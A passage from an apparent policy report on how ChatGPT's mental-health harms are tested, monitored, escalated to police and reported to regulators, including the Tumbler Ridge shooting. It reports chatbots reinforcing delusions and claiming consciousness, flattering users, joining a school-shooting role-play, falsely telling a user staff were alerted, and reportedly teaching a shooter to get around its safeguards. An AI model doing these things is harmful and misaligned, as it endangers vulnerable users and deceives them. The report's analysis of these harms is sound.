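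In more than 4,000 checks, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an error in a note can affect a user's later chats. For example, a note might say that a novelist is suicidal when only her character is. OpenAI also looked for side effects in everyday conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

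The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so ChatGPT would get no note that the man with the theory was losing sleep.

By October 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Digital Trends took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report. The improvement is large, but the figures are per response, and a long conversation has many responses. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a policy, about 63 percent of conversations with 100 responses would contain at least one violation. The true share is probably lower because failures tend to occur together, but companies should also report the share of conversations with no violations.

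OpenAI also consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new mental health benchmark. It tests whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. Unlike the October 2025 tests, it includes everyday conversations about stress and relationships, where a chatbot that always takes the user's side could do harm even if the user is not in crisis.

### Independent tests of delusional conversations

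OpenAI wrote the guides, chose the cases and trained the model, so tests by outsiders are an important check. In a September 2025 test by the City University of New York and King's College London, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a conversation with ChatGPT. By the end of 116 turns, the chatbot had named itself Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and started a log with him of evidence for the simulation. The model was GPT-5 Instant, presumably the August version that scored 27 percent on OpenAI's test, so the transcript gives an idea of what that score meant in practice.

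Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis” in Context*, then gave this transcript to five models as if each had written the earlier replies itself. They tested every model with none of the conversation, the first 50 turns and all 116. The new messages from Lee included a plan to stop his psychiatric medication and another to cut off his family. Human raters, who did not know which model had written a reply, scored four risky behaviours and four protective ones from 0 to 3. The averages were:

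| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the conversation grew, and often used the relationship with Lee to help him, for example by admitting that their earlier replies were wrong. Testing only single messages would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and missed some of the newer models' strengths. Even with no earlier conversation, Grok responded to a user's belief that his reflection was an evil being with instructions to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward.

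The study used only one transcript and usually one reply per question, but the gap between the two groups of models was very large. It tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, before the 2025 updates that made the model more flattering, so the version that people such as Allan Brooks used may have been worse.

Nicholls and colleagues tested the models through the API rather than the apps most people use, and API results can go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the API and some through the ChatGPT interface. It tested the same API connection twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Testers should therefore record the date of every run and repeat their tests after any change.

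Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 imaginary users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to make the imaginary users more realistic.

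In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these aren't the rates among real users, but the findings support OpenAI's claim that newer models are safer than GPT-4o. Transluce also found that apps were not generally safer than APIs, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

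The remaining failures often looked like ordinary help with a task. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model might urge a user to seek support and, in the same reply, write the farewell note the user had asked for. A grader who checked only for mention of a hotline would pass that reply. The grading guide therefore has to cover what the model should leave out as well as what it should include.

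### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. Testing the underlying model alone would not show whether these work. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, so it repeated those prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds.

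Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give one in more than a quarter of these cases, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reported that the rate at which it mentioned a hotline had fallen from 33 to 23 percent, and the rate at which it named a specific kind of professional from 68 to 58 percent.

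ChatGPT had improved in some ways. It refused explicit sexual role-play, and its replies were about half as long, which the institute considered easier for a teenager in crisis to read. In one case it recognized that a girl who had been purging was in physical danger and told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. But it still behaved like a friend. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that when a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

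The institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline. It also did not measure how much its raters agreed with each other. OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the institute's methods, especially the tests of alerts to parents. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, which makes a bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely.

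The institute also tested whether the safeguards would reach teenagers who lie about their age. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but test accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to ChatGPT for Teens, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Teenagers whose accounts don't switch would get none of the new protections, even if ChatGPT for Teens did well in a test.

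### A benchmark for every release

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for less dramatic behaviour, such as a model flattering users, claiming to have feelings or failing to say that it is an AI when someone treats it as a person. The test uses real opening messages from the WildChat collection and others that language models rewrote to make bad replies more likely. It has 969 messages and 3,147 checks, and another language model judges the replies.

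Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8 percent of checks. The rate was 19.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 3, released only 19 months before Grok 4.7, had the highest rate, at 67.3 percent. Grok did poorly in the New York and London study, but the two results are compatible because the studies tested different versions and behaviours.

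A model's overall score can improve while one behaviour gets worse. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower violation rate than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues recommend checking every behaviour separately at each release, including in later turns of a conversation. They have kept 229 longer conversations secret so that companies can't train their models on them. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on these too, which suggests that their progress is real. A company can likewise withhold some of its own cases from the people who train the model.

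On this benchmark's real opening messages, GPT-4o broke 34.8 percent of checks, hardly more than the 33.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model. A company that had relied on this test alone might have concluded that GPT-4o was not particularly dangerous. Companies therefore need several tests, including some with long delusional conversations.

### What happens after the chat

All of these tests measure the quality of the model's replies, but a reply that clinicians approve of may still fail to help the user. The man with the theory could read a careful, honest answer, decide the update has ruined ChatGPT, and take his equations to another company's chatbot. In OpenAI's records, this would look like a success, because a worrying conversation ended after a good reply.

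To find out whether a fix worked, someone has to ask users. Morrin (2026), in JMIR Mental Health, recommended measuring how certain people are of their beliefs after a conversation, how open they are to contrary evidence, whether they feel an urge to continue and how they sleep afterward. The paper also called for a system in which people could donate their transcripts and let researchers link those transcripts to the donors' health outcomes.

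A company may need a week or two to release a fix to everyone. If it picks at random who gets the fix first, it can ask volunteers with and without the fix whether they contacted a friend or a doctor, whether they still hold the belief and whether they have started using a different chatbot. Hospital admissions would be too rare to compare in such a short trial, so researchers would have to follow many more people for much longer.

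## Reviewing and escalating the cases of individual users

A better model may come too late for someone who is planning a suicide or a shooting this week, so staff have to read that person's conversation, judge the danger and decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI has described this process, and a mass shooting in Canada revealed how the company handled one case.

### From a flag to a decision

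OpenAI set out its procedure for possible violence on 28 April 2026. Reporters were then asking the company about new lawsuits over the Canadian shooting, which the post did not mention, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. A case can go through five steps:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
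2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation, and looks for a pattern over time. This is meant to separate, say, a crime novelist from someone with a plan.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, gives it a low priority, finds a violation or passes it on. If the user has committed an offence that calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, along with the person's other accounts. The user can appeal.
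4. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

To ban a user, reviewers only have to establish that the user broke a rule, but a referral requires them to predict what the user will do. They have to make that prediction from text that may be fantasy, and they can't question the user or call a relative.

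OpenAI did not publish the structured criteria or the number of cases that reach each step. Without those numbers, readers can't tell what share of deep investigations leads to a referral.

### Threats to others and self-harm

OpenAI treats a danger to the user differently from a danger to other people. In August 2025, it said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI again mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others.

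Altman has suggested an exception for minors, saying it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities when a young person expresses suicidal thoughts and the company can't reach the parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI had released no written policy on this by November 2025, and that Altman acknowledged the company had not decided which authorities to call or how serious the case would have to be.

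The people OpenAI may contact therefore depend on the kind of danger, and often on what the user set up beforehand:

| Situation | Needed beforehand | Whom OpenAI may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to others | Nothing | The police |
| Adult at risk of self-harm | A Trusted Contact who has accepted the role | That contact |
| Teenager in acute distress | A link between the teenager's and a parent's accounts | The parent |
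| Adult at risk of self-harm who has named no contact | – | Nobody, though ChatGPT suggests helplines |

Users who are a danger to themselves are often also a danger to others. The magazine Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings. A man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked it what happens to school shooters in court. A reviewer who saw only the conversation about suicide might have treated him as a danger only to himself. Reviewers handling either kind of case should be able to see signs of both dangers, even though this means reading more of a suicidal person's private messages.

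### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI announced alerts for parents in early September 2025, a few days after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and launched them later that month. Character.AI had introduced similar parental controls in March (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, software flags possible self-harm and sends the exchange to specially trained staff (Jackson, *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, 2025). If the staff also see signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversation, and OpenAI tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe.

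In May 2026 OpenAI offered adults something similar, which *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case. If the team decides that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no details from the chat.

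Warning the user first is honest, and it may prompt him to call his friend himself. But it also gives a user who doesn't want help a chance to delete the contact or close the app. OpenAI probably had little choice, since people would be unlikely to sign up for a feature that secretly reported on them.

The larger difficulty is getting people to sign up. In September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting up Trusted Contact could be challenging for someone in crisis. They would have to find the setting, choose somebody, admit to that person why they were asking, and wait for an answer. The feature suits people who prepare while they are well, so OpenAI should suggest it long before a crisis, for instance when a user mentions being depressed last winter. Trusted Contact also works only on personal accounts, according to heise's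 *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, so people who confide in ChatGPT through an employer's account can't use it there.

For its October 2026 report, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts for parents by opening more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. Its testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for an hour, but no parent account received an alert. In other tests, a few alerts arrived, but only for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*.

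OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). This could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. It is also possible that the system sends alerts only after a pattern builds up over weeks, in which case a teenager's first disclosure would never reach a parent. The institute could test these explanations by linking some new accounts, leaving them unused for a month and then running the same conversations.

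Either explanation should worry parents. A parent who links an account after a frightening evening will expect the alerts to work that night, and if they don't, a prominent notice on the settings page should warn them. Parents who expect to be alerted to a crisis may also ask their children fewer questions. California's Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed, will require such alerts from July 2027.

Meta also has a feature that alerts parents, according to techyes' *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*. Anthropic's published response to a possible risk of suicide is the banner with helplines, which needs no reviewer and does not alert anyone else.

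### How many reviewers an hour's target needs

OpenAI published its aim of reviewing every Trusted Contact case in under an hour, but did not say how often it succeeds.

OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case, reading one conversation from each of these people would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,700 people reviewing for 35 hours each. A company of OpenAI's size therefore has to let software settle most cases without human review.

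Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because it covers only people who have set it up. If one in a thousand of those 1.2 million had done so, the team would get 1,200 cases a week, or about seven an hour. Six full-time reviewers could get through that many in a week, but they couldn't review every case within an hour of its flag, because people also talk about suicide at night and on weekends. A company needs ten reviewers to keep two on duty around the clock, and more to cover holidays and busy evenings.

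A small shortage of staff soon causes long delays. If 1,200 cases arrive each week and the team can review only 1,000, then 5,200 will be waiting after six months. If the team reviews cases in order, a new case will then wait more than five weeks. Reviewing the most alarming cases first is better, but then who gets help depends on the classifier's ranking. Reviewers may never reach the cases near the bottom, which could easily include a quiet, articulate user with a definite plan.

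Reviewers' workload can also rise suddenly, for instance when staff make a detector more sensitive. Before making such a change, staff should estimate how many extra cases it will send to reviewers. A company that publishes its review times should include those for the slowest few percent of cases, since the average could be 40 minutes even if nobody reviewed anything one night until nine in the morning.

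### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems detected this and, a later lawsuit alleges, flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken a rule and whether to tell the police.

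About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed a user's violent ChatGPT messages. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The managers decided against it because they thought the messages did not meet the standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

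The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed this one.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people: the user's mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school. The shooter then committed suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

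OpenAI's representatives happened to meet with the government of British Columbia the day after the shooting. They did not mention the company's earlier concerns, and OpenAI did not ask for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until the following day, according to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*. The representatives may not have known yet that the company had banned the shooter. Even so, a company that reviews threats of violence should already have had a contact at the national police.

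Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa later that month. In a letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account now. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on its automated systems' thresholds. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for any of this, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Altman apologized to the town in April.

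### What went wrong with the June decision

In spring 2025, nobody at OpenAI was checking whether users were becoming delusional, so the company missed it. In June its detector found the right account, and several of the people who read the messages saw the danger and escalated the case to senior managers. The failure this time was in the rule those managers applied.

The managers may well have applied the standard correctly, since the attack came eight months later and probably wasn't imminent in June. A test of imminence works for a bystander who overhears somebody say that he is going to the school now, but it works much less well for a company that may see someone's first thoughts of an attack and nothing afterward. OpenAI still describes its standard as "imminent and credible" risk, and it hasn't explained how the new criteria would treat a credible danger that may be months away.

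Banning the user without telling anyone may have been the worst combination. The ban cut off the user's access for a while, but it also removed the account OpenAI could watch, and nobody else knew there was a reason to watch. Leaving the account open would have been hard to defend, since ChatGPT might have kept helping the user. When a company decides to ban someone over violence, it should therefore decide at the same time whether to refer the case. If it decides not to, it should set a date to check whether the person has returned.

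O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. If the criteria were also in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. There can't have been many cases in which a dozen employees had argued about calling the police, and rereading them all might have taken a few days. O'Leary did not say whether anyone reread them.

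Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved the eight people. The local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. Another report might not have changed anything, but officers who knew this history might have read the ChatGPT messages very differently from an OpenAI reviewer who didn't.

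A reviewer who asks only whether a user is dangerous can miss a fault in the model that affects other users, so every serious case should also go to the people who train the model. In September 2026 a journalist revealed some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history.

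### Fifteen to thirty referrals a year

The June case was one of several that divided OpenAI's staff. According to Mint's summary of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and decide when to call the police. OpenAI was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. The investigators wanted to make many more, but the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing what Altman had said internally.

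Two of the cases concerned school shootings. A high-school student in Tennessee seemed to be planning one with ChatGPT's help, and OpenAI had told the police. A teenager in Texas came home from school and role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of the school. ChatGPT took part in the role-play for hours. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and as far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

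Neither that outcome nor the shooting in Tumbler Ridge is enough to show whether the decision before it was right. Most teenagers who fantasize about violence never commit any, so a company could ignore nearly all of them and usually be lucky. It is better to judge each decision by what a reviewer could have known at the time. A real gun and a map of a real school are unusually specific for a fantasy, and it is hard to see why the Texas case deserved less attention than the one in Tennessee.

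Thirty referrals is very few for a product that already had more than 500 million weekly users, about one for every 17 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users posed a credible threat, so the number doesn't prove negligence. But the investigators, who had read the cases, thought it was too low.

### Earlier referral and its costs

The best argument for referring cases earlier is that the company doesn't have to be certain. Mother Jones pointed out that chatbot use gives at most a partial picture of a person. Specialists in *behavioural threat assessment*, who work with the police, schools and clinicians to judge whether someone is moving towards violence, can fill in the rest. Several told the magazine that high-risk cases involving chatbots, not only ChatGPT, were increasing. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, used the term "facilitated fixation" for the pattern in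 which a vulnerable person looks for validation and also gets a plan.

OpenAI's main counterargument is that police visits do harm, because officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and the whole family. A visit could go much worse if the person is psychotic or the officers expect a gunman. In a country where the police jail dissidents, a referral could lead to a user being imprisoned for writing a novel.

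How much this should count depends on the number of referrals. If OpenAI made 300 a year instead of 30, and nine in ten of the 270 extra people had never intended any violence, the police would contact 243 people needlessly and 27 who were dangerous. Many people would accept that, given the harm that resulted from one missed case in Tumbler Ridge. If the company instead forwarded everything a classifier flagged, there would be so many false alarms among the real threats that the police would soon stop reading the reports. The investigators were asking for something closer to the first scenario.

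Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because it affects people whom nobody reports. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them because it isn't a person. If he thinks the company might call the police, he may tell nobody, and then neither ChatGPT nor a reviewer can steer him towards help. Suicidal users could also keep quiet, even though OpenAI has said it doesn't refer their cases to the police, because few people read a company's rules on referral. Cox found that some users ask ChatGPT to keep their conversations confidential, apparently without realizing that people may read them. Companies can at least tell users plainly when staff may read a chat and when they may report it to the police.

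Therapists face a similar conflict. In much of the United States, the law permits or requires them to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and people still go to therapy. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant and can see him again, while a reviewer has only a transcript and ten minutes to assess it.

A company could reduce the harm from both missed threats and needless police visits by having options between doing nothing and calling the police. For a credible but distant threat, reviewers could first describe the case to an outside threat assessor without naming the user. If the assessor was worried, the company could pass the name to a specialist unit that would start by phoning the user's family or school. Such units don't exist everywhere, which is one reason to arrange contacts in each country before a case comes up, as OpenAI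 has now promised to do in Canada.

The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's old threshold for referring users to the police was too high. The company did not refer at least two cases that alarmed some of its own staff, and it would now refer one of them under its more flexible new criteria. The case for lowering the threshold for self-harm is much weaker, because the person at risk would lose trust in the company, and a friend or a crisis line will often help more than a police officer.

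### Users who are losing touch with reality

None of these procedures would help the man with the theory of the universe, because he threatens nobody and says nothing about suicide. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. It planned to train the model to tell him that sleep deprivation is dangerous and that he should rest. That is the right reply, but he may ignore it without anyone else knowing he is at risk.

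Such a person can also become dangerous without announcing a plan. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his paranoid beliefs, including his belief that she had tried to poison him, and had called the supposed poisoning a "betrayal". A reviewer checking his chats for targets and weapons might have found only a frightened man's complaints about his mother.

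OpenAI could extend Trusted Contact to cover these cases. Someone with bipolar disorder could name his sister while he is well, and agree that OpenAI should tell her if he seems manic. This would produce more false alarms than the present version, since a happy person with a new idea can sound manic. Reviewers would need clinical training to tell the difference. It would also miss people who had no psychiatric history and no reason to expect a breakdown, like some of those Hill interviewed.

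For these users, a relative is usually the first to notice, like the mother in Utah who couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. A company could give relatives a form that asks for the user's email address and a description of what is happening. A clinically trained reviewer would check the user's recent conversations and, if the concern seemed real, could switch the account to a more careful model or have ChatGPT offer the user help. The reviewer should not tell the relative anything about the chats, because an abusive husband could fill in the same form.

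## Reporting harms to regulators and the public

OpenAI explained its April 2025 mistake voluntarily. California and New York had not yet passed their laws on AI incidents, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until that August. Companies now have several reporting duties, but most would not have brought the harm of spring 2025 to a regulator's attention:

| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? | Would spring 2025 have triggered it? |
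|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
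| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for suicidal users | Once a year | Office of Suicide Prevention | Only in part, since reports start on 1 July 2027 | No, it would only have produced a count of referrals |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, including serious harm to health | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | The EU's AI Office | Yes for new models, from 2027 for older ones | Probably, once OpenAI suspected that ChatGPT had seriously harmed someone |

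### Incident laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services sets up the reporting system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares SB 53's deadlines with those in New York's RAISE Act. Both laws concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4o, so the laws might not have covered that model.

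Both laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. The law firm Wiley describes New York's version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means, for example, that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident by helping to build a biological weapon.
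- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The harm of spring 2025 fits none of these categories well. It reached people in separate conversations, so even a thousand cases would not have been a single incident. GPT-4o was behaving as its training had rewarded, though a lawyer might still argue that OpenAI had lost control of it. The fourth category covers only deception of the developer, and ChatGPT deceived a user, Allan Brooks, when it claimed to have alerted OpenAI's staff.

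Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so a user being suicidal wouldn't trigger it by itself. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents in New York, according to IRMI. A mother whose son had stopped taking his medication on ChatGPT's advice would then have somewhere to report it, but what happened to him wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

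### California's count of crisis referrals

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to publish its details. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. ChatGPT arguably fits this definition, especially with memory turned on. However, a company could dispute this, because an analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products sold as companions.

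From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. This number is hard to interpret because it would fall if an update made a model worse at recognizing distress, and a reader might think that fewer users were in trouble. In a case like Adam Raine's, the report would include the number of times ChatGPT suggested a crisis line but nothing else it told him.

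An earlier draft of the law would have required more useful figures. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but not to report the results. Neither version covered delusions.

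### Mental health in the European code

The EU's code of practice is the only one of the four that clearly covers the harm of spring 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must report serious harm to a person's health, and the code specifies that this harm can be mental or physical. A company must report the harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it, even without proof.

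The rollback of HH would probably not have required a report by itself, because OpenAI had not yet connected the update to any particular person's illness. Brooks's message to the support team might have required one, since anyone who read it properly would have had grounds for suspicion. But the deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start if support staff misread such a message.

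The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Google agreed to it but Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to report serious incidents if its models are in the most capable class, because the EU's AI Act itself requires this. The EU can start enforcing the rules for new models in 2026 and for existing ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

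### The letter from 42 attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, state attorneys general (2025) sent 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Replika, a list of 16 demands about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Attorneys general from 42 states and territories signed the demands, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), but those of California and Texas did not.

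Two of the demands dealt directly with detection and disclosure. The attorneys general wanted companies to:

- log incidents and corrective measures publicly
- keep a public timeline of their responses, for example within 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- publish the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations
- sort complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics
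- directly notify users who might have received harmful outputs.

They also asked for recall procedures, named executives responsible for these outputs, and a separation between decisions about safety and decisions about revenue.

OpenAI would have met some of these demands after releasing HH, since it patched the model quickly and soon published a timeline and an account of the training changes. But it did not publish complaint statistics, and it omitted the strange emails from March from its timeline.

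A company would struggle to meet the demands as written, because the letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which includes every wrong date and invented book title. If a company notified users of each one, nearly everyone would get constant warnings and ignore the important ones. Keeping the log and sending the notices would be practical under a narrower definition, such as outputs that confirm a user's belief that he is a prophet or under surveillance.

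The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and warned that companies might already be breaking state law. The letter had no legal force, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. ConsumerAffairs reported in *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* that OpenAI said it shared the concerns of the attorneys general and was reviewing the letter, while Google, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

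Some of the letter's signatories later went to court, including Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Matthew Platkin, who had co-led the letter as New Jersey's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March, after leaving office, on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman who says ChatGPT made her severely ill (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

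### The federal inquiry and the states' lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion-like chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry, which lets it demand answers without accusing anyone. It was right to ask about monitoring after release, but an inquiry about minors would not cover adults such as Brooks.

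Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous, and that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and keep them talking. It newly alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and that he bought one immediately. It also newly alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later killed himself, that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and then did not alert them.

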